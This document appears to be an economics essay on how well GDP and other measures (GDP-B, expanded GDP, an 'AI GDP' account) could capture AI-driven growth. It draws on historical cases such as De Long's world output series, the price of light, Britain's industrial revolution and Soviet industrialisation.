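Businesses often have to reorganise before they can benefit from a new technology. Economists have described this pattern for the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around AI for two years, and sales fall by 10%. Total hours stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10%, even though the firm is building something valuable. When the redesign is finished, productivity may jump even if AI has not improved any further.

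An investment boom can raise GDP before AI makes workers more productive, and the end of the boom can lower growth just as those gains begin. A new data centre adds to GDP during construction, before anyone knows whether its services will be useful. Imported computers make no immediate difference, though, because GDP counts them as investment and then subtracts them as imports.

Regulation can delay the effects even when the technology works well. Yudkowsky argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would bring it to patients hardly any sooner. AI that could design and build houses would likewise add little to output where the law prevents building them. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* adds that rules which keep AI out of housing or medicine may not keep it out of other important work. It suggests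 asking which statistic would have shown computers replacing typists. The number of typists would have shown this better than GDP.

Some of the most important uses of AI may never involve a sale. Kokotajlo imagines rival superpowers keeping their best systems for themselves. An AI company might also use its strongest model to speed up its own research. Statisticians value a firm's in-house research at cost, so if the company made ten times as many discoveries on the same budget, its recorded research spending would not change. The discoveries would affect GDP later, through products or lower costs.

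These delays may not last. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a November 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts that GDP will miss many of AI's effects but argues that a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would eventually show up in it. Kokotajlo could agree, since the effect might still show up too late.

### US growth up to late 2026

The latest US figures show a strong quarter but an unremarkable year. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The 8 December edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 4.9% outside farming, the fastest since 2020.

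| US measure | Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | Over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 4.3% | about 2.2% |
| Productivity, businesses outside farming | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Productivity, non-financial corporations | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Productivity, manufacturing | −0.5% | −0.1% |

The yearly GDP figure is an average of the last four published quarterly rates. Single quarters vary too much to show a trend. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) charts annualised growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Revisions are also large. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 has risen to 2.2% from the 1.5% in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, and *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, by the economist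 Menzie Chinn (2026), reports estimates that growth will slow to 2.9% in the next quarter.

Productivity is a better signal of AI's effects than GDP, because GDP also rises when people work more hours. But productivity is just as volatile, and the data firm Haver Analytics finds that stable patterns begin to appear only in eight-quarter averages. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

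The 5.0% rise for non-financial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, is much more striking, but it is preliminary, and this series has had large revisions before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recently cut its estimate of these companies' productivity growth in 2025 from 2.9% to 2.1%.

AI's abilities have grown much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a person. According to the Windows on Theory post, that length had been doubling about every seven months and had reached 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Sixteen more months at that pace would bring it to about 11 hours. The best systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

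Since the 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, coding assistants have improved through many successive versions, as Christiano expected, and US output has stayed close to its trend, as Yudkowsky expected. Neither result settles the argument, because both men were predicting what would happen when AI became far more powerful.

Kokotajlo reports hearing that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to world growth of 8% a year by 2025. Growth was far below that rate. This is evidence against early transformative AI only if several years of unusual growth must come first, which Kokotajlo denies.

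### Explanations the figures cannot separate

One explanation for the gap is that tests exaggerate how useful AI is. The Windows on Theory post notes that models do better on well-defined tasks than on the messier tasks of ordinary work. Even on METR's tasks, raising the required success rate to 80% cut the length of task GPT-5 could handle to about 26 minutes. Another explanation is that AI is already very useful but firms are still learning how to use it. Either would produce ordinary growth today, but the second would lead to faster growth later even if AI stopped improving.

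AI could also be transforming an industry too small to affect GDP much. By the post's figures, software makes up about 2% of the economy, so automating all of it would raise GDP by at most about 2%, unless it also made other industries more productive. Spread over four years, that would be half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth varied by more than that from year to year without a clear trend, from 2.0% in 2023 to 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025.

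AI's contribution could be larger than it appears, because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without it. If the underlying rate were still the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, AI and other new influences would account for 0.9 percentage points of the past year's 2.4% growth. If it were the long-run average of 2.2%, they would account for only 0.2 points. The post cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add about 0.1 points a year to GDP growth, and Goldman Sachs's forecast of about 1.5 points. The productivity data could fit an effect of either size, depending on the underlying rate assumed.

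Other possibilities are that AI's benefits mostly go uncounted in the national accounts, that bottlenecks elsewhere hold back output, or, as Wentworth argues, that falling prices reduce the weight of whatever improves fastest. National totals cannot show whether the cause is one of these or slow adoption. Workers' share of business output fell to a record low of 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, but either automation or higher profit margins could produce such a fall.

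Figures for individual industries would be more informative if they also showed how much each industry used AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in 2025 productivity rose in 35 of 46 trade industries but only 15 of 30 selected service industries. Productivity in wholesale trade rose 4.4%, as output grew and hours fell. AI could have caused that, but so could better warehouses or a change in what wholesalers sold.

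## The case for extending the accounts

If GDP leaves out much of what AI does for people, one response is to measure more. Statistical offices already estimate the rent that homeowners would pay as tenants. Many economists who specialise in measurement think these offices could deal with AI similarly, by collecting new data and estimating values for things that have no price. They see the known gaps in GDP as reasons to extend it, and think a fast-changing economy makes this work more urgent.

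### Where the statistics would go wrong

Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, look for the gaps that transformative AI would open in the national accounts. The simplest is the use of free services. In May 2025 ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so about 96% of its users paid nothing. The accounts include the subscriptions but record no household consumption of ChatGPT by the free users.

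Firms' use of AI is hard to see for a different reason. AI services that firms buy are an intermediate input, and official surveys usually group them with other software. Two British surveys found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys rarely ask how much firms spend on it or what they use it for.

Quality is a larger problem, because real GDP is supposed to treat a better service as more of that service. Suppose a clinic spends $100 on each diagnosis and gets 80 out of 100 right. With AI, it spends $50 and gets 95 right. A statistician who measures the clinic's output by its costs will find that it fell by half. One who counts diagnoses will find no change, and one who counts correct diagnoses will find that output rose by 19%. Statistical offices often value health care and public services by their costs, so they could mistake such an improvement for a decline.

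Hedonic methods work best when a product's features are visible and fairly stable, as they are for cars, but AI services change quickly and their improvements are harder to list. AI could also make prices harder to track. If an airline sets each fare according to the customer's browsing history, statisticians have no single ticket price to follow from month to month.

AI can also change how a firm works without changing what it buys or sells. Coyle and Poquiz compare this to the arrival of steam power. If anyone had compiled tables of trade between industries at the time, they would have shown more steam engines going into cotton mills and more cotton coming out. They would not have shown the factory system, which someone could have seen only by counting new factories and urban textile workers. Today the gains would appear in total factor productivity, the output growth left over after accounting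 for extra labour and capital. Because it is a remainder, it gives little clue to what caused the gains.

Measured output could fall even as life improves. If a chatbot gives sound medical advice, some patients will no longer need a paid appointment, and statisticians will record fewer sales. Household robots could have a similar effect on estimates of unpaid work. Statisticians often value housework by multiplying the hours people spend on it by the wage of someone who does it for a living. At $20 an hour, ten hours a week comes to $10,400 a year. If a robot takes over eight of those hours, the estimate drops to $2,080, though the house is just as clean. This method counts only human work and would need to include the robot's work too.

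Coyle and Poquiz want statistical offices to collect a wide range of new information:

| Gap | Possible data |
|---|---|
| Better services | Performance tests, customer ratings and reviews |
| Personalised prices | Logs of individual purchases |
| Changing jobs | Survey questions about tasks, linked records of firms and workers |
| Reorganised production | Audits of how work flows through a firm, time taken to produce each unit |
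| Machines doing housework | Time-use surveys, logs from apps and smart devices |
| Value of data | Prices from data exchanges, firms' own valuations |
| Computing spread across borders | International tables of trade between industries, records of emissions |

Private companies hold much of this information, so statistical offices would need legal and technical arrangements for sharing it. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for these statistics, makes some progress on the rules by listing AI as a separate type of software and treating data as an asset. It recommends valuing data by the cost of producing it. This is practical, but a set of training data can become more valuable as AI improves, even if its cost stays the same.

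### Paying people to give things up

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) puts a money value on new and free goods by estimating how much someone would have to be paid to go without a good for a time. This amount measures consumer surplus, the benefit a buyer gets beyond the price, which for a free good is the whole benefit.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, applied the method to Facebook. In 2016 and 2017 they offered each of 2,885 American users a sum, chosen at random from twelve amounts between $1 and $1,000, to stay off the site for a month. To encourage honest answers, they carried out the choices of one participant in every 200, and checked for 30 days that those who had accepted money stayed away. The median user would have accepted $42.17 a month, or about $506 a year.

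The researchers then estimated how Facebook would affect US growth between 2003, just before its launch, and 2017:

- **Value in 2017.** Multiplying $506 by 202 million users gives $102 billion, about 0.5% of that year's GDP.
- **Value in 2003.** Facebook didn't exist, so there is nothing to add.
- **Effect on growth.** Including the $102 billion raises real growth over the 14 years from 28.8% to 29.5%, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

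A second version of the calculation relies on a "reservation price", the price at which a typical user would not have wanted Facebook. Nobody observed this price in 2003, so the researchers estimated it. Their preferred figure of $2,152 a year raises average growth from 1.83% to 1.91%, while $780 gives 1.84% and $8,126 gives 2.20%. The $8,126 figure comes from the same experiment as the preferred one, but includes the responses to the $1 and $1,000 offers. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how researchers treat people who refuse large sums.

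Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked a similar question about AI chatbots. They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, offering between $1 and $500 to give up all such tools for a month. Unlike the Facebook offers, these were hypothetical. Including all the tools matters because giving up ChatGPT is easy if Gemini is still available.

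| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payment required per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment required per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The totals use the mean, which is the right choice for adding up everyone's benefit, but a minority of enthusiastic users accounts for most of that benefit. Using the median, as the Facebook study did, would give only about $16 billion for March 2026. The mean also depends on the $500 limit, because about 12% of people refused $500 and their true valuations could be much higher.

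The latest estimate of generative AI's benefit in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* is $183 billion for July 2026, up $67 billion in a year. The United States produces more than $30 trillion of output a year, so counting that increase would raise annual growth by only about 0.2 percentage points. GDP is therefore not currently missing explosive growth by leaving out the benefits of free chatbots.

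### Expanded GDP

Hulten and Nakamura (2019), in *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century*, focus on how efficiently people turn purchases into well-being. A free traffic app, for example, gets drivers home sooner and saves them petrol, but GDP records only the drop in petrol sales. Expanded GDP, or EGDP, adds what people would be willing to pay for such improvements. If new information made everything people bought 2% more useful to them, EGDP would be 2% higher than GDP. Estimates of the missing value of free online information range from about $100 billion to more than $1 trillion a year. In a thought experiment that also corrected errors in price indexes, Hulten and Nakamura found that growth could be a percentage point higher. They propose publishing EGDP in a satellite account, which would supplement official GDP without changing it.

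### Measuring the AI sector

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff working paper, start from production instead. They estimate how much AI the United States produces from the computers that run it, so their figures include free use. The calculation has five steps:

1. **Computing capacity.** They combine the electricity use of AI data centres with the power needs and speed of each type of chip. Capacity in 2025 was equivalent to about 10.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.
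2. **Spending.** They multiply the hours each type of chip runs by its rental price, which gives $37 billion for 2023 and $219 billion for 2025.
3. **Use.** They assume that half of the capacity goes to developing models and half to inference, which means running finished models to answer requests. There is little public data on the true split.
4. **Price of inference.** They track the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. The price of a given amount of text falls by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. But answers also get about 2.2 times longer each year, so the effective price falls about 16-fold, or 94%.
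5. **Progress in training.** Better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of given performance by about two-thirds a year.

Inference output grows about 39-fold a year because spending rises about 2.4-fold and each dollar buys about 16 times as much. Training output grows almost ninefold a year because computing capacity roughly triples and each unit of capacity produces nearly three times as much.

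| Growth in the US AI sector | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 145% | 142% |
| Physical computing capacity | 212% | 214% |
| Inference output, adjusted for quality | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Training output, adjusted for quality | 782% | 788% |
| Total AI output, adjusted for quality | 2,290% | 2,271% |

The totals are simple averages of the inference and training rates because each activity accounts for half of the spending. The Fisher formula that BEA uses for GDP would give about 1,750% in both years. So even with only two products, the choice of index changes the result by more than 500 percentage points when the products grow at very different rates. Real output grows far faster than spending under either formula.

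The value of this growth is less clear. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) points out that quality adjustments of this kind measure improvements in the product, and users may place little value on extra speed or power beyond a certain point. Korinek and McKelvey also acknowledge that test scores are an uncertain guide to economic usefulness. But in one respect their price index understates the gains, because a new top level of performance enters it only in the month after it appears. The index therefore captures existing abilities becoming cheaper but leaves out the initial benefit of new ones.

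Most of this growth does not show up in GDP because prices fall almost as fast as output rises and much of the output is an intermediate input. Computer chips followed the same pattern for decades. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if every improvement in AI had passed directly into final goods. They do not think this happened and accept that errors in measuring AI are still too small to matter much overall.

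Better chips and free websites mostly helped people do things, so human time and attention limited the gains. In future, AI might replace human labour and remove that limit. The price of AI would then depend more on the wages of the people it competes with and less on the price of last year's models. If that price stopped falling so quickly, growth in AI capacity could start to show up in GDP, perhaps abruptly.

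### AI as a trading partner

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a new total called "AI GDP". They imagine every data centre and AI laboratory on an island that trades with the human economy. The island imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. It also trains models, which count as investment because they will be useful in later years. Chips add nothing to the total in the year the island buys them, because they are imports.

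| Part of US AI GDP in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Training and research | 109.6 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Labour in data centres | −0.4 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

The result is similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. It depends on rough assumptions, such as that AI companies charge customers 1.5 times the cost of the computing they use.

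Real AI GDP grew even faster than AI output, by about 2,600% a year, because the island's imports grew more slowly than its output. In 2023 dollars, it rose from $42 billion to $31.2 trillion in two years, about the size of the whole US economy. But nobody would have bought so much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure does not mean that AI now produces as much as everything else in the country. Valuing today's smartphones at 1960 prices has the same weakness.

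The island is more useful for tracking a sector that official statistics scatter across cloud computing, software and professional services. A finance ministry that relies on taxing wages, for example, would want to know how quickly a possible substitute for workers was growing, even if GDP was barely changing. Spending, computing capacity and nominal AI GDP can all help measure that growth, despite the problems with the real total.

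### Better data and a missing quantity

Trammell accepts that such repairs could fix the problems they address. A perfect GDP-B survey, for instance, would solve the usual problem of new goods that arrive free or very cheap. But Trammell argues that unless everyone has the same homothetic tastes, the repairs are better ways to measure "a quantity that does not exist".

Better data can close a measurement gap, the difference between a published figure and a correct one, but it cannot remove path dependence, where measured growth depends on the order in which changes happen. Estimating the value of home cooking, for example, fills a gap but also adds a good whose share of the total changes as people become richer. Growth in the extended accounts can therefore still depend on whether home cooking improved before or after everything else.

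The objection applies to measuring growth over time, which many of the new figures don't do. The value of unpaid housework in 2026 and the nominal AI GDP of $250.7 billion are each sums at one year's prices. The payment someone would need to give up chatbots next month also exists whatever their tastes are. Most of the data that Coyle and Poquiz want, such as hours spent on a task or time to produce each unit, would be informative without being combined into an index.

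Quality adjustment is more vulnerable. If a model with the same abilities becomes 16 times cheaper, it makes sense to say that a dollar buys 16 times as much. But some new models can do things that no number of older ones could, and better test data would not solve this problem.

In its simplest form, EGDP depends on the special conditions. The formula assumes that when everything people buy becomes 2% more useful, their utility also rises by 2%. Homothetic tastes allow a utility function with this property, but tastes in general do not. Hulten and Nakamura also leave out differences between individuals, because adding up gains to different people would require value judgements.

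GDP-B has a better defence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for many kinds of tastes in their calculations and treat homothetic ones as a special case. But they note that there are many ways to put a money value on a change in well-being, one for each set of prices, as in the earlier bread economy. This kind of measure therefore has many correct answers instead of none. Better surveys could make each answer more accurate, but they wouldn't determine which one to use.

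The choice matters more as the economies being compared become less alike. Researchers can ask people today to give up Facebook for a month, but they can't easily do the same for everything invented over the next 50 years.

Over a year or two, spending patterns usually change little, so path dependence is likely to be small and measurement gaps may be the larger source of error. Closing those gaps would also make the forecasts easier to test, since Erdil and Besiroglu assume, in defining explosive growth, that statistical offices include new kinds of products. But for comparisons over decades, Trammell expects no single index to be enough and suggests choosing a measure to suit the question. Energy use would show how quickly civilisation was using up the universe's resources. For well-being, Trammell favours a measure developed with Jones, based on interest rates and the value people place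 on reducing their risk of death.

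## Whether earlier jumps in growth could be measured

Economists have tried to measure the move from hunting to farming and the move from farming to industry, two changes as large as the ones in these forecasts. A forecast of another jump would mean little if some reasonable measures showed growth speeding up in those cases and others didn't, but it could still be useful if they all showed a speedup and differed only in its size.

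### Counting output in people

For most of human history, nobody recorded output. The Romans took censuses, but Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* notes that nobody systematically estimated a nation's income until at least the 17th century. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts at a long-run series for the world, one by the economic historian Angus Maddison and one by De Long.

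De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, went back a million years by multiplying population by income per head:

- **Population.** De Long used figures compiled by the economist Michael Kremer, which rise from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 900 million in 1800.
- **Income since 1820.** Maddison had estimated this by valuing past output at 1990 prices.
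- **Income before 1820.** From the early 19th century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when incomes were higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per head. De Long assumed that the same relationship held earlier and inferred incomes from population growth.

In De Long's preferred series, income in 10,000 BC was $93 per head, so 4 million people produced about $0.37 billion. By 1500, population had risen 106-fold but income per head only 1.5-fold, so almost all the growth in output came from population growth.

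The justification comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that when people can produce more food, more of their children survive, and the population grows until everyone is poor again. De Long defended this assumption when reprinting the paper as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). European settlers in the Americas, who had plenty of land and food, roughly doubled in number every generation. World population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, doubling about once in a thousand years. De Long infers that most people could barely feed themselves, but admits that this amounts to making up data "out of thin air".

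This is also why Hanson counts output in people living at subsistence. As long as new abilities mainly led to more people, population was a fair measure of those abilities. This unit also avoids the problem of relative prices. Hunters ate game and farmers ate grain, but if each diet counts as one person's subsistence, Hanson doesn't need to know what a deer was worth in wheat.

The unit leaves out everything beyond survival. De Long cites studies of skeletons in which men in farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches for men before farming. The farmers also had more signs of malnutrition and disease. Farming therefore increased total output enormously but probably made the average person worse off. A measure of well-being might have fallen even as total output clearly rose.

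Income per head is uncertain even over long periods. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) compares De Long's method with estimates that Maddison published later. Between AD 1 and 1000, income per head rises from $404 to $494 by De Long's method but falls slightly, from $467 to $453, in Maddison's estimates. Population rose by more than half over the same period, so total output grew in both cases, 1.9-fold with De Long's incomes and about 1.5-fold with Maddison's.

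### Two histories of the move to industry

After 1800 output grew much faster than population, so economists could no longer estimate it by counting people. They had to compare candles with light bulbs and horses with cars. Maddison's method values only the goods that existed at each date and makes no allowance for the narrower choice people had in the past. De Long remarked that having to spend a modern income only on goods made before 1800 would be miserable, yet this method would record no loss.

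De Long therefore added an allowance for new goods. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods available. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending went on kinds of goods that had not existed in 1800. Older kinds made up the other quarter, so he treated the range of goods as four times as wide and multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four. He called this "somewhat arbitrary" in effect and also published a series without it, named "ex-Nordhaus" because Nordhaus had argued for such corrections.

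| Year | World output with the allowance | Without the allowance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | $0.37 billion | $1.38 billion | 3.7 |
| AD 1 | $18.5 billion | $68.7 billion | 3.7 |
| 1800 | $175 billion | $650 billion | 3.7 |
| 1900 | $1,103 billion | $2,052 billion | 1.9 |
| 1990 | $27,540 billion | $27,540 billion | 1.0 |

The two series give the same figure for 1990 because both use that year's dollars. One series allows for today's wider choice of goods, which makes the past look poorer and so lowers every figure before 1990. Growth before 1800 is the same in both.

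Between 1800 and 2000, output rose 234-fold with the allowance for new goods and 59-fold without it, or by 2.8% and 2.1% a year. Between AD 1 and 1800 it had grown by about 0.125% a year, so growth became 22 or 16 times as fast. Even the lower series would have to overstate growth since 1800 by a factor of about 46 for there to have been no acceleration, and allowing for new goods only makes growth faster.

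The level of output is much less certain. If income in 10,000 BC counts as subsistence, the average person in 1500 had about 1.5 times subsistence income in both series. The average person in 2000 had 70 times subsistence income in one series and 18 times in the other. The two series therefore agree on income in multiples of subsistence only for the period when people lived near subsistence.

The factor of four is open to doubt. Roodman rejects the allowance because the variety and quality of goods also improved before 1800, and nobody knows by how much. If Trammell is right that some new goods could not be replaced by any quantity of old ones, then no single multiplier is correct.

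New evidence also keeps changing the estimated timing of growth. The economic historian Emanuele Felice, quoted in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, reports that Europe's income per head in 1500 was probably above $1,000, compared with Maddison's estimate of $771. The higher figure implies that European growth was faster before 1500, and slower over the next three centuries, than Maddison had thought.

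### The price of light

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus tested ordinary price indexes on light, a service that has stayed the same throughout history. People have made light with wood fires, oil lamps, candles, gas and electricity, but a lumen, the standard unit of visible light, is the same whatever its source. Nordhaus could therefore calculate the price of light itself from the cost of each fuel and the amount of light each device gave.

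An ordinary price index follows the prices of things people buy, such as candles and lamp fuel. When a new product replaces an old one, statisticians often link the two price series as if the products were equivalent. According to Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, which summarises Nordhaus's figures, a whale-oil candle gave about 0.10 lumens per watt and an early gas lamp about 0.25. If the two fuels cost the same per unit of energy, switching to gas would have cut the price of light by 59%, but the linked index would show no change. The index could also miss the gains from the electric bulb of 1883, which gave 2.6 lumens per watt, and the compact fluorescent bulb of 1992, which gave 68.

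Nordhaus found that conventional price indexes overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800. Estimates of real light output based on those indexes would therefore understate its growth by a factor of about a thousand.

The effect on total output depends on light's share of spending. If light had always made up 1% of spending, correcting a thousandfold error would raise total growth over the two centuries by only about 7%, because 1,000 to the power of 0.01 is 1.07. For the error to reach De Long's factor of four, goods measured as badly as light would have to make up a fifth of all spending over the whole period.

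Most goods have not changed as much as light. Sichel found in *The Price of Nails since 1700* that the quality-adjusted real price of nails fell about 15-fold from its peak. Nordhaus had also classed lighting separately from basic foods, which changed little, and from goods that improved greatly but remained recognisable. The error for light is therefore a poor guide to the error for other goods.

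Old prices would exaggerate the importance of light just as badly. Fouquet and Pearson's *Seven centuries of energy services* estimates that the average Briton in 2000 used 6,500 times as much light as in 1800, at less than a three-thousandth of the price. If people in 1800 spent 1% of their income on light, then at 1800 prices the light used by the average Briton in 2000 would have cost 65 times the average income of 1800, even though GDP per head had risen only 15-fold.

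### Britain's industrial revolution

In the 1980s economic historians concluded that Britain had industrialised more slowly than they had thought. The standard figures, from Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959*, put growth in national output at about 2.1% a year between 1780 and 1801 and 3.1% between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts cut the first figure to 1.32%, and Crafts and Knick Harley later put the second at about 1.9%.

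The weight given to each industry was an important part of the dispute. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew by 2,200% and iron output by 350%, while most other industries grew by between 40% and 200%. An older index by the economist Walther Hoffmann assumed that industries without data grew as fast as the average of the others, which effectively doubled the weights of cotton and iron from 6% to 12% each.

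If every other industry doubled its output, total industrial output would rise 3.4-fold (2.8% a year) with the lower weights and 4.8-fold (3.6% a year) with the higher ones, even though both calculations use the same output figures for cotton and iron. But the revisions to Deane and Cole's figures also reflected new evidence about particular industries, so the choice of weights does not explain the whole difference.

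Wrigley points out in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that estimates of the British economy in the mid-19th century have barely changed since Deane and Cole. If growth up to then was slower, as the revised estimates suggest, Britain must have been richer in the 18th century than Deane and Cole had supposed.

Both accounts show growth speeding up. Crafts estimated growth of 0.69% a year for 1700 to 1760, about half the rate for the last two decades of the century. Between 1780 and 1831, output rose about 3.8-fold on Deane and Cole's figures and 2.3-fold on the revised ones. That difference matters a great deal for judging whether the change was sudden, but it doesn't affect whether industry eventually transformed the economy.

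### Soviet industrialisation at early and late prices

The Soviet Union is a better test of how much the choice of base year matters, because economists valued roughly the same output at several sets of prices. Between 1928 and 1937 the country greatly expanded its heavy industry and began making many machines it had previously imported. The economist Warren Nutter, who studied this growth, compared measuring it to measuring how much a caterpillar grows when it turns into a butterfly.

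*Soviet industrial production, 1928–1950* (Harrison, 1997) collected the competing estimates. Abram Bergson had valued the economy's output at factor cost, which is what producers paid for labour and capital. Richard Moorsteen had studied machinery, and Alexander Gerschenkron had valued Soviet machinery at American prices.

| Output | Prices used | Rise from 1928 to 1937 | Approximate growth per year |
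|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (Bergson) | 1928 | 2.75-fold | 11.9% |
| Whole economy (Bergson) | 1937 | 1.62-fold | 5.5% |
| Whole economy (Bergson) | 1950 | 1.60-fold | 5.4% |
| Machinery (Moorsteen) | 1927/28 | 17.9-fold | 37% |
| Machinery (Moorsteen) | 1937 | 8.9-fold | 27% |
| Machinery (Moorsteen) | 1955 | 5.5-fold | 20% |
| Machinery (Gerschenkron) | US, 1939 | 5.3-fold | 20% |

Growth is higher when measured in the early prices because of substitution bias, as in Whelan's US figures for 1998. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect when they find it in Soviet data. The effect was much weaker where less had changed. In Nutter's figures, food output rose 1.8-fold in 1928 prices and 1.7-fold in 1955 prices, and textile output rose by about a third in either year's prices.

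Most of the change in relative prices had happened by 1937. From then until 1940, the economy grew by 22% at 1937 costs and 18% at 1950 costs, so the choice of base year mattered less than before.

Official statisticians claimed that national income had risen 3.9-fold by 1937, though they used a narrower definition of output than Bergson. Harrison (2000), in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*, explains how new products could inflate such figures without anyone inventing data. Soviet planners valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27", but a new machine had no 1926/27 price, so in the early years they used its price when mass production began or its average price over the first three months. Those prices reflected the high costs of early production and several years of general inflation. Planners didn't lower them when the machine became cheaper to make, and didn't raise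 the old prices of food and clothing. By 1937 heavy industry, defence and machine-building made up half of industrial output at these prices, but only 35% at current wholesale prices.

Rosefielde (2003), in *Tea Leaves and Productivity*, reports that Bergson came to blame the pricing of new goods for most of the gap between the official growth rate and the 11.9% in the table. The economist Stanley Cohn recalculated the figures and concluded that this pricing was not the full explanation.

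The same accounting rules could also hide growth. During the Second World War, mass production more than halved the prices of existing weapons. The statistics counted new weapons at low wartime prices but older models at high pre-war prices, so the fastest-growing products got too little weight. Official figures put defence output in 1944 at 3.1 times its 1940 level, while Harrison's estimate is 3.9 times. Quickly falling prices in a machine economy could cause the same error.

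Every estimate shows rapid growth, but this time even its rough size is ambiguous. Growth of 5.5% a year is fast but familiar, while 11.9% is extraordinary. The Fisher index of Bergson's first two figures, a compromise between them, is 2.11 over the nine years, or growth of 8.7% a year.

If early prices exaggerated an automated economy's growth in the same proportion, growth of 30% a year at early prices would be about 13% at late prices. That would still be several times today's rate but well below the usual threshold for explosive growth. The gap could easily be larger, since relative prices in an automated economy might change more than Soviet prices did.

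### A steady acceleration or a few jumps

Even if total output clearly sped up, the way it did so matters for forecasting. One possibility is that growth jumped a few times and was roughly steady in between, as in Hanson's growth modes. Another is that a larger economy has always tended to grow faster. Roodman tested the second idea in a paper written in 2020 and posted as a preprint in 2026. Apart from random shocks, the model is:

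$$\frac{dY/dt}{Y} = sY^{B} + \delta$$

Here $Y$ is world output, $s$ is the strength of reinvestment, and $\delta$ accounts for wear and tear. The scale effect $B$ determines how strongly growth responds to the size of output. If $B$ is zero, growth doesn't depend on size. Roodman estimates $B$ at 0.55 using data since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output multiplies the reinvestment term by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

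If wear and tear is small, each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. The last doubling of world output took about 19 years, up to 2019, so the next would take 13 years and the one after that 9. An endless series of these doublings would take only about 41 years in total, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, partly because growth since 1960 has been slower than the model predicts for an economy that large.

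Roodman does not expect infinite output, because a model that predicts it is missing something that would eventually matter, such as the limits on Earth's energy and natural resources. In one simulation that includes damage to natural resources, output collapses instead of exploding. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

Large errors in the early data barely change these results:

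| Data | Scale effect | Median date of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series, to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Earliest figures cut by 63%, later ones by less | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Earliest figures raised 2.7-fold, later ones by less | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, to 2000 only | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, to 2000 only | 0.52 | 2022 |

The last date has passed, but it was a median, which leaves a 50% chance of a later explosion. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's series without the allowance for new goods and also finds that growth rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, so the pattern doesn't depend on that allowance.

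The model's fit depends on using total output. When Roodman fitted the model to output per person, output in the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BC. A single equation cannot easily produce thousands of years of flat incomes followed by two centuries of rapid growth.

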